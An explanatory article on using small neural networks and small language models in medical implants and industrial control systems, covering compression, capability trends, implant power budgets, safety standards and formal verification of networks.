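# Small AI Models in Medical Implants and Critical Infrastructure: Capability, Assurance and Failure

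## Small AI models, implants and control systems: the background

A neural network is a computation whose constants, called parameters, come from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The largest networks need data centres to run, but others are small enough to run inside the device that uses them, such as a phone, a motor drive or a chip beside the brain.

Medical implants and industrial plants already contain computers that act on the physical world without a person approving each action. A brain stimulator sends pulses of current into tissue, and a reactor's control system moves valves and control rods. Most of these computers follow rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can check line by line, which nobody can do with a trained network. If capable models keep shrinking, they could be used to regulate a stimulator or a reactor. The evidence needed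 to justify that would depend on the kind of model and where in the system it sits.

### Two kinds of small model

"Small model" refers to two very different things. An *embedded network* does one task inside a device and has between thousands and a few million parameters, occasionally fewer. The networks in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which balance a pole on a cart or fly a quadrotor, are at the lower end. They take up between 536 bytes and 7.5 kilobytes of permanent memory on a microcontroller, a complete computer on one cheap chip. A *small language model* is a general-purpose text model that can run without a data centre. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) puts their size at hundreds of millions to a few billion parameters.

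A typical embedded network also behaves differently from a language model. It takes a fixed number of sensor readings and returns a fixed number of outputs after the same amount of arithmetic every time, and an engineer can write down the range of every input. A language model accepts any text and builds its answer one word fragment at a time, so its inputs and running time are harder to bound.

An implant can hold only an embedded network. According to *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (Darvishi, 2026), a microcontroller may have a few tens or hundreds of kilobytes of working memory, while even a heavily compressed language model with one billion parameters needs about half a gigabyte. A power station has mains electricity and ample space for equipment, so it could run an embedded network in the controller beside a pump or a language model on a server near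 the control room. Language models are kept out of a plant's safety functions for reasons other than lack of space.

### How a model gets small

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. One billion parameters take 2 GB at 16 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) reports measured sizes for a seven-billion-parameter model of about 13 GB at 16 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits, which closely follow this rule.

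*Quantisation* stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Suppose a block of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can distinguish sixteen levels, so the software chooses a step of 0.1 and stores each parameter as a whole number from −8 to 7, along with one copy of the step size for the block. A parameter of 0.234 becomes 2, and the device reads it back as 0.2. The missing 0.034 cannot be recovered, and every other parameter in the model is rounded in the same way. Developers can round a finished model, or they can imitate the rounding during training so that the model adjusts to it. Imitating the rounding takes more computation but, as Maliakkal and colleagues note, often preserves more accuracy at very low bit counts.

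PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes an extreme case of compression, in which the company shrank a model with 27 billion parameters from 54 GB to 3.9 GB, or little more than one bit per parameter, so that it would fit on a phone. The average score on the company's own tests fell from 85.0 to 76.1. Mathematics lost under 4 points, while the ability to operate software tools fell from 80.0 to 66.0. PrismML describes tool use as staying "within a few points" of the original, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point drop.

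*Pruning* removes the parts of a network that contribute least to its output. Developers can delete individual connections, which leaves scattered gaps in the network, or whole units and layers, which leaves a smaller network with a regular structure. Ordinary chips process networks with gaps inefficiently, so a model with fewer operations is not always faster. *Enhancing Field-Oriented Control of Electric Drives with Tiny Neural Network* (2025) reports that a pruned version of a 1,400-parameter motor-control network needed less arithmetic than the original but took longer to run on an industrial microcontroller.

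Combining compression methods can badly damage a model. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) covers 120 configurations of four language models. Quantisation to 8 bits alone reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. Using one 4-bit format and also pruning the smallest parameters broke the model in all 16 combinations tested. The broken models still produced fluent-looking text that made no sense, so a user who only glanced at the output could easily miss the fault.

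In *distillation*, a large "teacher" model labels the training examples for a small "student". The student learns from the teacher's full spread of preferences among the possible answers, which carries more information than the single best answer. Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, used it to shrink a controller for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which electrodes send pulses into structures deep in the brain. Their training penalised the student by

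$$L = \tau^2 \sum_a p_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}{p_{\text{student}}(a)}$$

where $a$ runs over the possible adjustments to the stimulation, $p$ is the weight that each network gives to an adjustment, and $\tau$ sets how evenly the weights spread over the less favoured options. The penalty is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. A second penalty pushed the student towards less internal activity, to save power.

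The team trained 80 students and tested them on a computer model of a rat's brain circuit. Eighteen came within 3 percentage points of the teacher's effect on the diseased rhythm, but 21 did worse than no stimulation. Past a certain point, the students stopped treating the disease. A simulated rat circuit is very different from a patient, but these results suggest that a compressed controller can be much more than slightly worse than the original.

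The remaining option is to design small from the start. For language models this means training a compact model directly, while for embedded networks it often means processing the data before it reaches the network. In one of Darvishi's examples, a motion sensor produces 375 raw readings in two seconds. Conventional signal processing reduces these to 33 numbers that describe the strength and rhythm of the movement, and a very small network can classify those.

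### Inside a patient

An implant that adjusts its own treatment works as a *closed loop*, measuring the result of its last action and using it to set the next one. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) divides the loop into sensing a signal from the body, decoding that signal into an estimate of the patient's state, and stimulating. A learned model could do the decoding or choose the stimulation. The simplest alternative is to stimulate whenever the strength of a certain brain rhythm exceeds a threshold. *Machine-Learning-Powered Neural Interfaces for Smart Prosthetics and Diagnostics* (Shaeri, Liu and Shoaran, 2025) reviews chips that use more complex methods than this, several of which rely on decision trees or linear classifiers. One pair of chips applies a linear classifier to brain signals to distinguish 31 handwritten letters. An embedded neural network therefore has to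 outperform methods that are much easier to inspect.

An implant's energy supply limits the rest of its design. Non-rechargeable stimulator batteries last 2 to 5 years on average, according to *Meta-analysis and review of rechargeable implantable pulse generators*, and replacing the unit requires surgery. In *10-year clinical outcomes of subthalamic nucleus versus pallidal deep brain stimulation*, which followed 156 people with Parkinson's disease, surgeons removed 317 generators with spent batteries from 153 of them between the second and tenth years. *Overcoming failure*, a review of implanted devices, reports that the risk of infection is higher at a replacement than at the first operation. A model that drains the battery faster can therefore harm the patient, even if all its outputs are correct, by making replacement surgery more frequent.

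Heat sets a separate limit. *ITRUSST Consensus on Biophysical Safety for Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation* summarises the general rule that no outer surface of an implant with its own power source may be more than 2 °C above the body's normal 37 °C, unless the tissue's exposure stays under a limit that combines temperature and time, or the maker can justify an exception. *Time Multiplexed Active Neural Probe with 1356 Parallel Recording Sites* describes a probe that sits in the brain tissue itself and was designed to a limit of 1 °C of heating.

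A unit set in the skull is limited more by its battery than by heat. *Comparative analysis of energy transfer mechanisms for neural implants* cites a simulation in which such a unit could run at 75 milliwatts before the nearby tissue became too warm. That load would drain a 5 watt-hour battery, the size Nguyen and colleagues assume, in under three days. They allot less than one milliwatt to an always-on controller, and even half a milliwatt would drain the battery in a little over a year.

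A typical implant should last more than a decade, according to *Neuromodulation in 2035*, and nobody supervises it for nearly all of that time. The clinician sees the device only at appointments, and the patient may be asleep when its neural network misreads a signal. The implant therefore has to contain whatever corrects the mistake.

### Inside a plant

Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment *operational technology* (OT). *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of lecture notes on the OT security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the main types of system. A water tank shows how they fit together. A sensor measures the level, and a local controller reads the sensor many times a second and opens or closes the inlet valve. A supervisory system gathers and displays readings from this and many other tanks,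 and lets operators change the target level. A separate safety system, ideally with its own sensor and valve, shuts the inlet if the water rises past a safety limit, whatever the controller is doing.

The same model would need very different evidence at different points in this arrangement. If it advises the operators, a person still has to act on a bad suggestion before it has any effect. If it runs the local controller, a bad output moves the valve and the safety system has to limit the damage. If it is inside the safety system, there would be little except relief valves and thick walls to limit the damage when it fails.

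The local controller also imposes strict timing. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports work on the control system of MAST-U, a British fusion experiment that corrects the shape of its plasma 10,000 times a second. Several standard programs for running neural networks were unsuitable because they requested memory from the operating system during a calculation, which makes the delay unpredictable. The team built a server that reserves all its memory at the start. On a test machine, a single network met the 10,000-per-second rate up to the 90th percentile of its running times and finished in under 0.2 milliseconds at the 99th. Because a control cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds, the slowest runs could miss the deadline, and a controller has to be on time even in the worst case. A language model that generates its reply fragment by fragment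 is unsuitable for such a loop.

### Why designers want the model on the device

The most obvious reason to run a model locally is speed. According to Lu and Miao, a responsive stimulator for epilepsy reacts to brain activity within roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds. A round trip to a distant server could use up much of that time, and a lost connection would interrupt the treatment. Radio transmission also uses energy that an implant can't spare. Darvishi adds privacy as a reason, since raw recordings can stay on the device. Many plant operators deliberately keep their control networks separate from the internet, and a model that depended on a remote service would require a connection between the two.

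Running a model locally makes it harder to monitor and update. A company that hosts its model in a data centre can watch the inputs, spot a new kind of error and replace the model the same day. The maker of an implant sees only the data that the device had room to store and the clinic downloads. If a fault turns up in a model that ten thousand patients carry, the maker has to reach every device. A wireless link makes that easier but also gives attackers a way in. Each update also changes the tested model, so some of the testing has to be repeated.

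### What "safe enough" means

A system is *safety-critical* if its failure could kill or seriously injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Developers of such systems often have to present an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For a stimulator, the top claim might be that the device never delivers a harmful current. One branch of the argument would cover the circuit that caps the current and include its test results. Another would cover the software that chooses a level below the cap. The developer has to state which evidence supports which claim, so a reviewer can challenge any of those links.

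The international standard IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) for industrial safety functions. Each level sets a numerical limit on how often a function may fail dangerously.

| SIL | Chance of failure when needed, for a function needed no more than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
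| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours is one in about 11,400 years. Nuclear plants have their own sector standard, IEC 61513, which adapts the general approach.

These figures suit a relay that wears out or a valve that sticks, but they suit a trained network poorly. If its parameters are fixed and its hardware is sound, a network in a given state always returns the same output for the same input, whether or not that output is correct. Its failure rate is therefore how often it receives inputs that it gets wrong, and nobody can state that rate without knowing what inputs it will receive.

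*Distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, makes this harder. Ordinary changes can cause it, and Darvishi lists a different microphone gain, a sensor mounted another way and a new enclosure. Shaeri and colleagues point out that in an implant the electrodes move and the brain itself changes, so the signal slowly becomes different from the one the network was trained on. Joint guidance from nine government agencies, including CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, lists the gradual drift of process models as a risk for industrial plants (*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*).

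Careless testing can hide the problem. If developers cut one long recording into short windows and randomly assign them to training and test sets, the test windows are near-copies of the training ones. The model then scores high even if it would perform poorly on a new patient or a worn pump. Darvishi recommends splitting the data by person, place or recording session.

Implant makers follow ISO 14971 instead of using SILs. It requires them to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. IEC 62304 sorts the software into three classes by the worst harm its failure could contribute to: no injury (A), injury that is not serious (B), or death or serious injury (C). For this classification, the standard as amended in 2015 requires the maker to assume that the software will fail, with a probability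 of 1, and consider how that could harm the patient. Software whose failure could kill belongs in class C unless something outside the software, such as a hardware limit on the current, reduces the remaining risk.

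## Measurements of model size, capability and power

How soon a capable model could fit inside an implant depends on how fast models are shrinking and how much memory and energy the device can spare. Researchers have measured both, but have mostly used a different kind of model for each.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, proposed the best-known measure of shrinkage in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They compare every language model with a family of reference models. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its *effective size* is 12 billion and its *capability density* is 3. In symbols,

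$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model has and $\hat N$ is the number a reference model would need to match its score.

To estimate $\hat N$, the group first trained six small models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct worked answer, and fitted the formula

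$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

where $D$ is the amount of training text, counted in word fragments called tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Most of these models were too weak to score above chance on the tests themselves. The group therefore took larger, well-trained models of its own, measured both their loss and their scores, and fitted an S-shaped curve that converts one into the other. Working backwards through the two curves turns any model's score into the size of a reference model trained on one trillion tokens.

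The group applied this to 29 open models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The scores came from five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (logic), MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the later MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density achieved by each date followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

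$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B$$

With $t$ in days, $A$ was about 0.007, so maximum density doubled about every 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 open models, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. In that version, maximum density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, an increase of about 11-fold a year ($2^{12/3.5} \approx 11$).

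Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Of the several pruned or distilled models they checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it was made from, so the law does not mean that an existing model can be halved in size every few months without losing capability.

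### What the density figure hides

Benchmark questions circulate online and end up in training data, so a model may score well because it has already seen the answers. The density calculation can exaggerate this effect, because near the top of an S-shaped curve a slightly higher score corresponds to a much lower loss and therefore a much larger effective size. The group left out models given extra training on instructions, but acknowledges that some developers mix such material into the main training and that some models are over-tuned to the tests. The group's own MiniCPM models are also among the densest it measured, and the reference models used for comparison were trained on MiniCPM's training text.

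An average score is also a poor measure of safety. Two models of the same size that each answer 80% of the questions correctly have the same density, even if one fails on obscure history and the other on simple subtraction, a difference that would matter greatly to a plant engineer. Density also cannot be calculated for the leading commercial models, because their makers do not publish parameter counts.

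The most informative test of the law used facts. The year in which a particular bridge opened cannot be worked out from anything else, so a model has to store it, and earlier experiments put the storage capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Using the results of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, he fitted

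$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 t$$

with $t$ in months. If the densing law applied to these facts, a model of fixed size would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may have been zero. In a similar comparison on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that depends heavily on reasoning, models of fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

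Li says this falsifies the law, which seems too strong because the Tsinghua group never claimed to have measured obscure facts. His scoring also counts refusals as wrong answers, which could hide some real improvement, since several newer models refuse more often than their predecessors. But a tenfold gap is hard to explain by refusals. Most likely, reasoning compresses well while stored knowledge barely compresses at all. Models with fewer than one billion parameters scored close to zero on the third of the seven levels, where the largest open models reached 97%.

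The same data show how models respond when they lack a fact, which matters at least as much in a control room. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer the most obscure questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time and almost never declined. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini gave a wrong answer in only 3% to 4% of such cases. Training evidently has a large effect on this behavior, but accuracy scores don't reflect it because a refusal and a confident error both earn zero.

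### Other estimates of progress

Most other researchers measure how much less computation developers need each year to train a model to a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year.

Near the bottom of that range, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the required computation halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far, then averages the slopes using subjective weights. A commenter on its LessWrong copy thought 60 was too high for this kind of progress and 3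 too low.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also takes roughly that position. It guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Trend lines fitted to a handful of models have given rates as absurd as 30,000 times a year, and a critic has argued that one of its author's earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast.

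The figure of 10 times a year does not confirm the densing law's 11, because the first measures savings in training computation and the second measures growth in density. Training a language model takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A developer who halves the parameters, doubles the training text and gets the same score has therefore doubled the density without saving any training computation. Training text grew so much between Llama-1 and Llama-3 that some of the rise in density must have come from longer training. The distinction hardly matters to a device maker, since someone else pays for the training and the device only has to run the resulting model.

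It is less certain whether the improvement extends to very small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. The largest gains are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude, so they could be far off. Even so, these estimates are no basis for expecting an embedded network with 20,000 parameters to improve 11-fold a year, because none of them measured such networks.

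### How capable small models are in 2026

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the scores of open models that run on a MacBook Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The best score rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, which the article describes as a doubling every 10.7 months. This figure cannot be compared with the densing law's 3.5 months, because a score of 20 on such an index does not mean twice the ability of a score of 10.

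The memory figures are more useful here. Gemma 4 26B A4B takes 14 GB at 4 bits per parameter and scores 31. A heavily compressed GLM-4.6 takes nearly eight times as much memory, about 110 GB, and scores only two points higher, at 33. This is an example of the densing law, and it helps anyone who wants to run a model in a workshop or a control room. It helps much less with implants, because even PrismML's phone model needs thousands of times the working memory of a microcontroller.

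### What a small chip can hold

In July 2026 a developer known as slvDev ran a language model on a microcontroller, as Killian (2026) reported in *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* describes how the developer arranged the memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 14.9 MB. The chip has 512 KB of fast memory, and the board adds 8 MB of slower working memory and 16 MB of flash, the permanent storage that normally holds a device's program.

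About 25 million of the model's parameters are in lookup tables. The model reads only a few rows for each token, around 450 bytes, so the tables can stay in slow flash storage. The part of the model used in every calculation takes up about 2 MB of working memory, and the intermediate results are kept in the fastest memory. With this arrangement, the board produces 9.88 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

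The model can write only short, mostly coherent children's-style stories. It cannot answer questions, follow instructions or recall facts. It was trained on a collection of simple stories, but the developer says the deeper limit is that only about 4 million parameters do anything like reasoning. The lookup tables raise the parameter count without adding to those 4 million. slvDev also published a second model that only answers questions about espresso, which suggests that a model running on a chip of this size can handle one narrow subject but not general conversation.

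Hardware built for the body runs even smaller networks. In 2026, the University of Chicago announced a stretchable computing patch whose transistors use both electric current and the movement of ions through a gel. Each transistor can hold a numerical value, such as a network parameter, and the manufacturing method fits 10,000 transistors into a square centimetre. At one parameter per transistor, a billion-parameter model would need a patch of ten square metres.

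Researchers hope to use the patch to treat ventricular fibrillation, in which abnormal electrical waves race through the heart. They would stop the waves with small pulses placed just ahead of each one, instead of one massive shock. On recorded data from a donor human heart, the patch located the wavefronts with 99.6% accuracy, even when stretched to more than one and a half times its normal length. That is impressive for a soft material, but the test did not show that the patch can stop fibrillation, and an error in locating a wavefront could misplace a pulse. In a second demonstration, the patch assessed heart-attack risk from vital signs and health data with 83.5% accuracy, so it was wrong in about one case in six.

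*An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface with Low-Latency On-Device AI* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built on an ordinary microcontroller with two processor cores. One core samples up to 128 recording channels 20,000 times a second. The other runs the neural network, so a slow calculation cannot disturb the sampling. The team tested two networks that estimate the speed of a monkey's fingertip from recorded brain signals. The smaller network fits entirely on the chip and accounted for 62.7% of the variation in speed. The larger one needs external memory and accounted for 64.1%, so the extra size added only 1.4 percentage points on this task.

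The system can respond to a nerve signal with an electrical pulse in 189 microseconds. One core detects a spike above a threshold and triggers stimulation by the other, without using a neural network, so this result does not show that a network can make a treatment decision that quickly. The system's two networks work on 0.8 seconds of activity, divided into 20 successive intervals of 40 milliseconds. The device shows that a research circuit board can run small networks and react quickly.

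### The power budget of an implant

The most complete energy figures for an implanted controller come from Nguyen and colleagues, whose distilled brain-stimulation networks appeared earlier. Their network is a *spiking* one, in which units communicate by brief pulses and use little energy between them. They trained the original with reinforcement learning, or trial and error against a reward, and counted the cost of stimulation in the reward itself:

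$$r = \begin{cases} -\kappa\,(b-\theta) & \text{if } b > \theta \\ R\left(1 - \alpha\,\dfrac{E}{E_{\max}}\right) & \text{if } b \le \theta \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the diseased brain rhythm, $\theta$ is the highest acceptable strength, and $E$ measures the stimulation current, up to a maximum $E_{\max}$. The remaining letters are constants. The network can only lose points while the rhythm is too strong. Once the rhythm is under control, the network earns more points by stimulating less.

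In a simulation that alternated between healthy and diseased states, the network delivered 80% less electrical charge than continuous stimulation. A conventional controller that switches on and off at set thresholds delivered 57% less. The comparison is based on a single run of a simulated rat circuit. The threshold controller also could not adjust the strength of its pulses, so a better-tuned one would have come closer to the network's reduction.

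Two other networks trained with the same reward were small enough to fit on a small chip, but both failed. One turned the stimulation down until it had no effect on the disease, and the other kept every setting at its maximum regardless of the simulated animal's state.

The team then measured the power of a compressed version of the network on a specialised chip and estimated the stimulation power for a human patient. For pulses of 3.5 volts lasting 90 microseconds, 130 times a second, through a resistance of 1,000 ohms, the power reaching the tissue is

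$$P = \frac{V^2 f \delta}{Z} = \frac{3.5^2 \times 130 \times 0.00009}{1000} \approx 0.14 \text{ mW}$$

Stimulator circuits waste more than half of what they draw, so at 45% efficiency the battery has to supply 0.32 mW. The resulting budget is short:

| | Power drawn | Life of a 5 Wh battery |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous stimulation, no network | 0.32 mW | about 1.8 years |
| Stimulation chosen by the network | 0.05 mW | |
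| Running the network | 0.52 mW | |
| Network and its stimulation together | 0.57 mW | about 1 year |

By Nguyen and colleagues' own figures, the controller uses more power than it saves, although they present it as efficient enough not to cancel the savings in stimulation. The network saves 0.27 mW of stimulation but uses 0.52 mW, so the battery would run out sooner than with simple continuous stimulation. The chip processes one second of brain activity in about 0.3 seconds and idles at less than 0.1 mW. If it made one decision a second and idled in between, total power would fall to about 0.28 mW and the battery would last around two years. That is slightly longer than with continuous stimulation, but the calculation leaves out the radio, the clock and the other electronics.

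### A language model on ten years of battery

If the same battery had to last ten years, the whole implant could draw

$$\frac{5 \text{ Wh}}{87{,}660 \text{ h}} \approx 57 \text{ microwatts}$$

This budget of about 57 microwatts is a tenth of what the spiking network and its stimulation use. Stimulation alone would take about 46 microwatts, leaving 11 for everything else. A generous assumption is that a language model could use all 57.

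To produce one token, a standard language model reads every parameter once. One billion parameters at 4 bits each come to 4 billion bits. The energy per bit varies with the type of memory and the distance the data travel, so this estimate uses an assumed range of 1 to 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading alone then uses 4 to 40 millijoules per token, and the implant could produce one token every 70 seconds to 12 minutes. A 100-token answer, about a paragraph, would take between 2 and 19 hours. Producing one token a second would require memory that uses 0.014 picojoules per bit.

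The calculation leaves out the energy used for arithmetic and the power drawn by idle memory, so real hardware would be slower. Measurements from the spiking chip provide a rough check. The chip uses 0.164 millijoules for about 16,800 elementary operations, each involving one stored parameter, or roughly 10 billionths of a joule per parameter with all overheads included. At that rate, a billion-parameter model would produce one token every two days. A chip designed for a large model would have much less overhead per parameter, so this figure is best taken as an upper limit.

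At 1 picojoule per bit, running a billion-parameter model at one token a second needs 70 times the implant's available power. The densing law would close that gap in about six doublings of density, or 21 months, if it held for models as small as 14 million parameters, but nobody has shown that it does. A model that size would have to perform as well as a billion-parameter model does today, with half as many parameters as the storytelling model on the microcontroller. Li's results make it unlikely that it could hold the same knowledge, however well it reasoned.

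A rechargeable battery would change these estimates more than any plausible improvement in density. At the 75 milliwatts that one simulation allowed for a unit implanted in the skull, the memory could support 2 to 19 tokens a second under the same assumptions. A patient could recharge the battery every two days, so a small language model inside the body is not physically impossible. But recharging that often would be a heavy burden for a model that the patient's phone could run instead.

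### Power at a plant

Equipment on mains electricity avoids this power limit. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a conventional network on a small commercial AI computer, the Jetson Orin Nano, which drew 5.7 watts. That is 100,000 times the power their implant could use if its battery were to last ten years, and it would empty the battery in under 53 minutes. Beside a pump, the same computer would use about 50 kilowatt-hours a year, which is negligible for a power station or waterworks. Memory is not an obstacle either, since a 14 GB model fits on an ordinary laptop.

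Computing hardware is also getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues assumed that the computing power available at a fixed price doubles every 2.1 years and calculated that, together with rising density, the effective size of the largest model a given sum can run doubles every 88 days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the hardware doubling time for AI chips at 1.7 years, which would shorten the 88 days to about 85. Nearly all of the trend comes from rising density in the models, so the doubts about contaminated benchmarks and missing facts also apply to it. But a plant operator does not need the trend to continue, because hardware that can run a capable language model already fits in a control cabinet.

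## Mathematical proof about small networks

Testing shows only how a network behaves on the inputs engineers try, and even a simple network has far more possible inputs than anyone could try. If the network is small enough, engineers can instead prove that it stays safe over a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. This is probably the strongest safety argument for small networks over large ones.

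The proof starts with a property written as a formula. For a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of safe outputs, the property is

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y$$

or "for every $x$ in $X$, the output is in $Y$". For the water tank described earlier, $X$ could be every combination of sensor readings in which the tank is more than 95% full, and $Y$ could be the outputs that close the inlet valve. A program called a *verifier* then tries to settle the question. It either proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a *counterexample*), or gives up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if everything it claims to prove is true, and *complete* if it proves every property that is true.

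### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, two internal units and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

ReLU, a common rule for such units, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose $y$ sets a current with a safe limit of 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation works out the range of possible values at each step through the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is above the limit, so the method can't prove the network safe. The bound is loose because it adds two maximums that cannot occur together, since $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is 1 and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is −1.

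A better method keeps the inputs in the formula. Between −2 and 2, ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so $\text{ReLU}(z) \le (z+2)/2$. Using this line for both units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which tightens the bound somewhat, but 3 is still too high. Both methods are forms of *bound propagation*. They are fast and sound but not complete, so they can fail to prove a true property, as they do here.

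The remaining looseness comes from replacing ReLU with a straight line. A verifier can avoid this by treating the inputs that make a unit *active* (its sum is positive) separately from those that make it inactive. If the first unit is inactive, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 2, so that case is finished. If the first unit is active, $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2$, but the straight line for $h_2$ still allows $y$ to reach 3, so the verifier splits that case again.

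| First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Either | $y = h_2 \le 2$ |
| Active | Inactive | $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ |
| Active | Active | $y = 2x_1 \le 2$ |

The output never exceeds 2, so the network is safe. This procedure, called *branch-and-bound*, starts with an easily computed bound, stops if that bound proves the limit holds, and splits the problem if it doesn't. If the limit had been 1.9, the verifier could have returned the input (1, 1), where $y$ is exactly 2, as a counterexample.

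### Why the work can grow exponentially

The two units in the example have four combinations of active and inactive, but the example needed only three cases. A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations. For 300 units the maximum is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a verifier must be able to rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) goes through the proof that finding a violation is *NP-complete*. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method solves these problems quickly in every case.

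Checking is quick because a guess about which units are active fixes whether each ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero. The network is then linear, so standard software can quickly find out whether any input with that activation pattern breaks the property.

The hardness comes from logic puzzles. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every one of $n$ clauses, such as "A or B or not C", holds. A network can represent the puzzle with a unit $c_i$ for each clause, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Extra units make sure that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and a last unit computes

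$$\text{ReLU}\big(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n - (n-1)\big)$$

which is 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. But this describes the worst case, and networks trained for practical tasks can be much easier.

### What verifiers can handle now

The oldest benchmark for these tools is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose 45 networks each have 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and chooses a weak or strong turn to either side or "clear of conflict". As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recount in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the engineers who designed the software wrote down nine properties it should have. One is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when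 another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, each a specific set of measurements that an engineer can examine. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses bound propagation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139.

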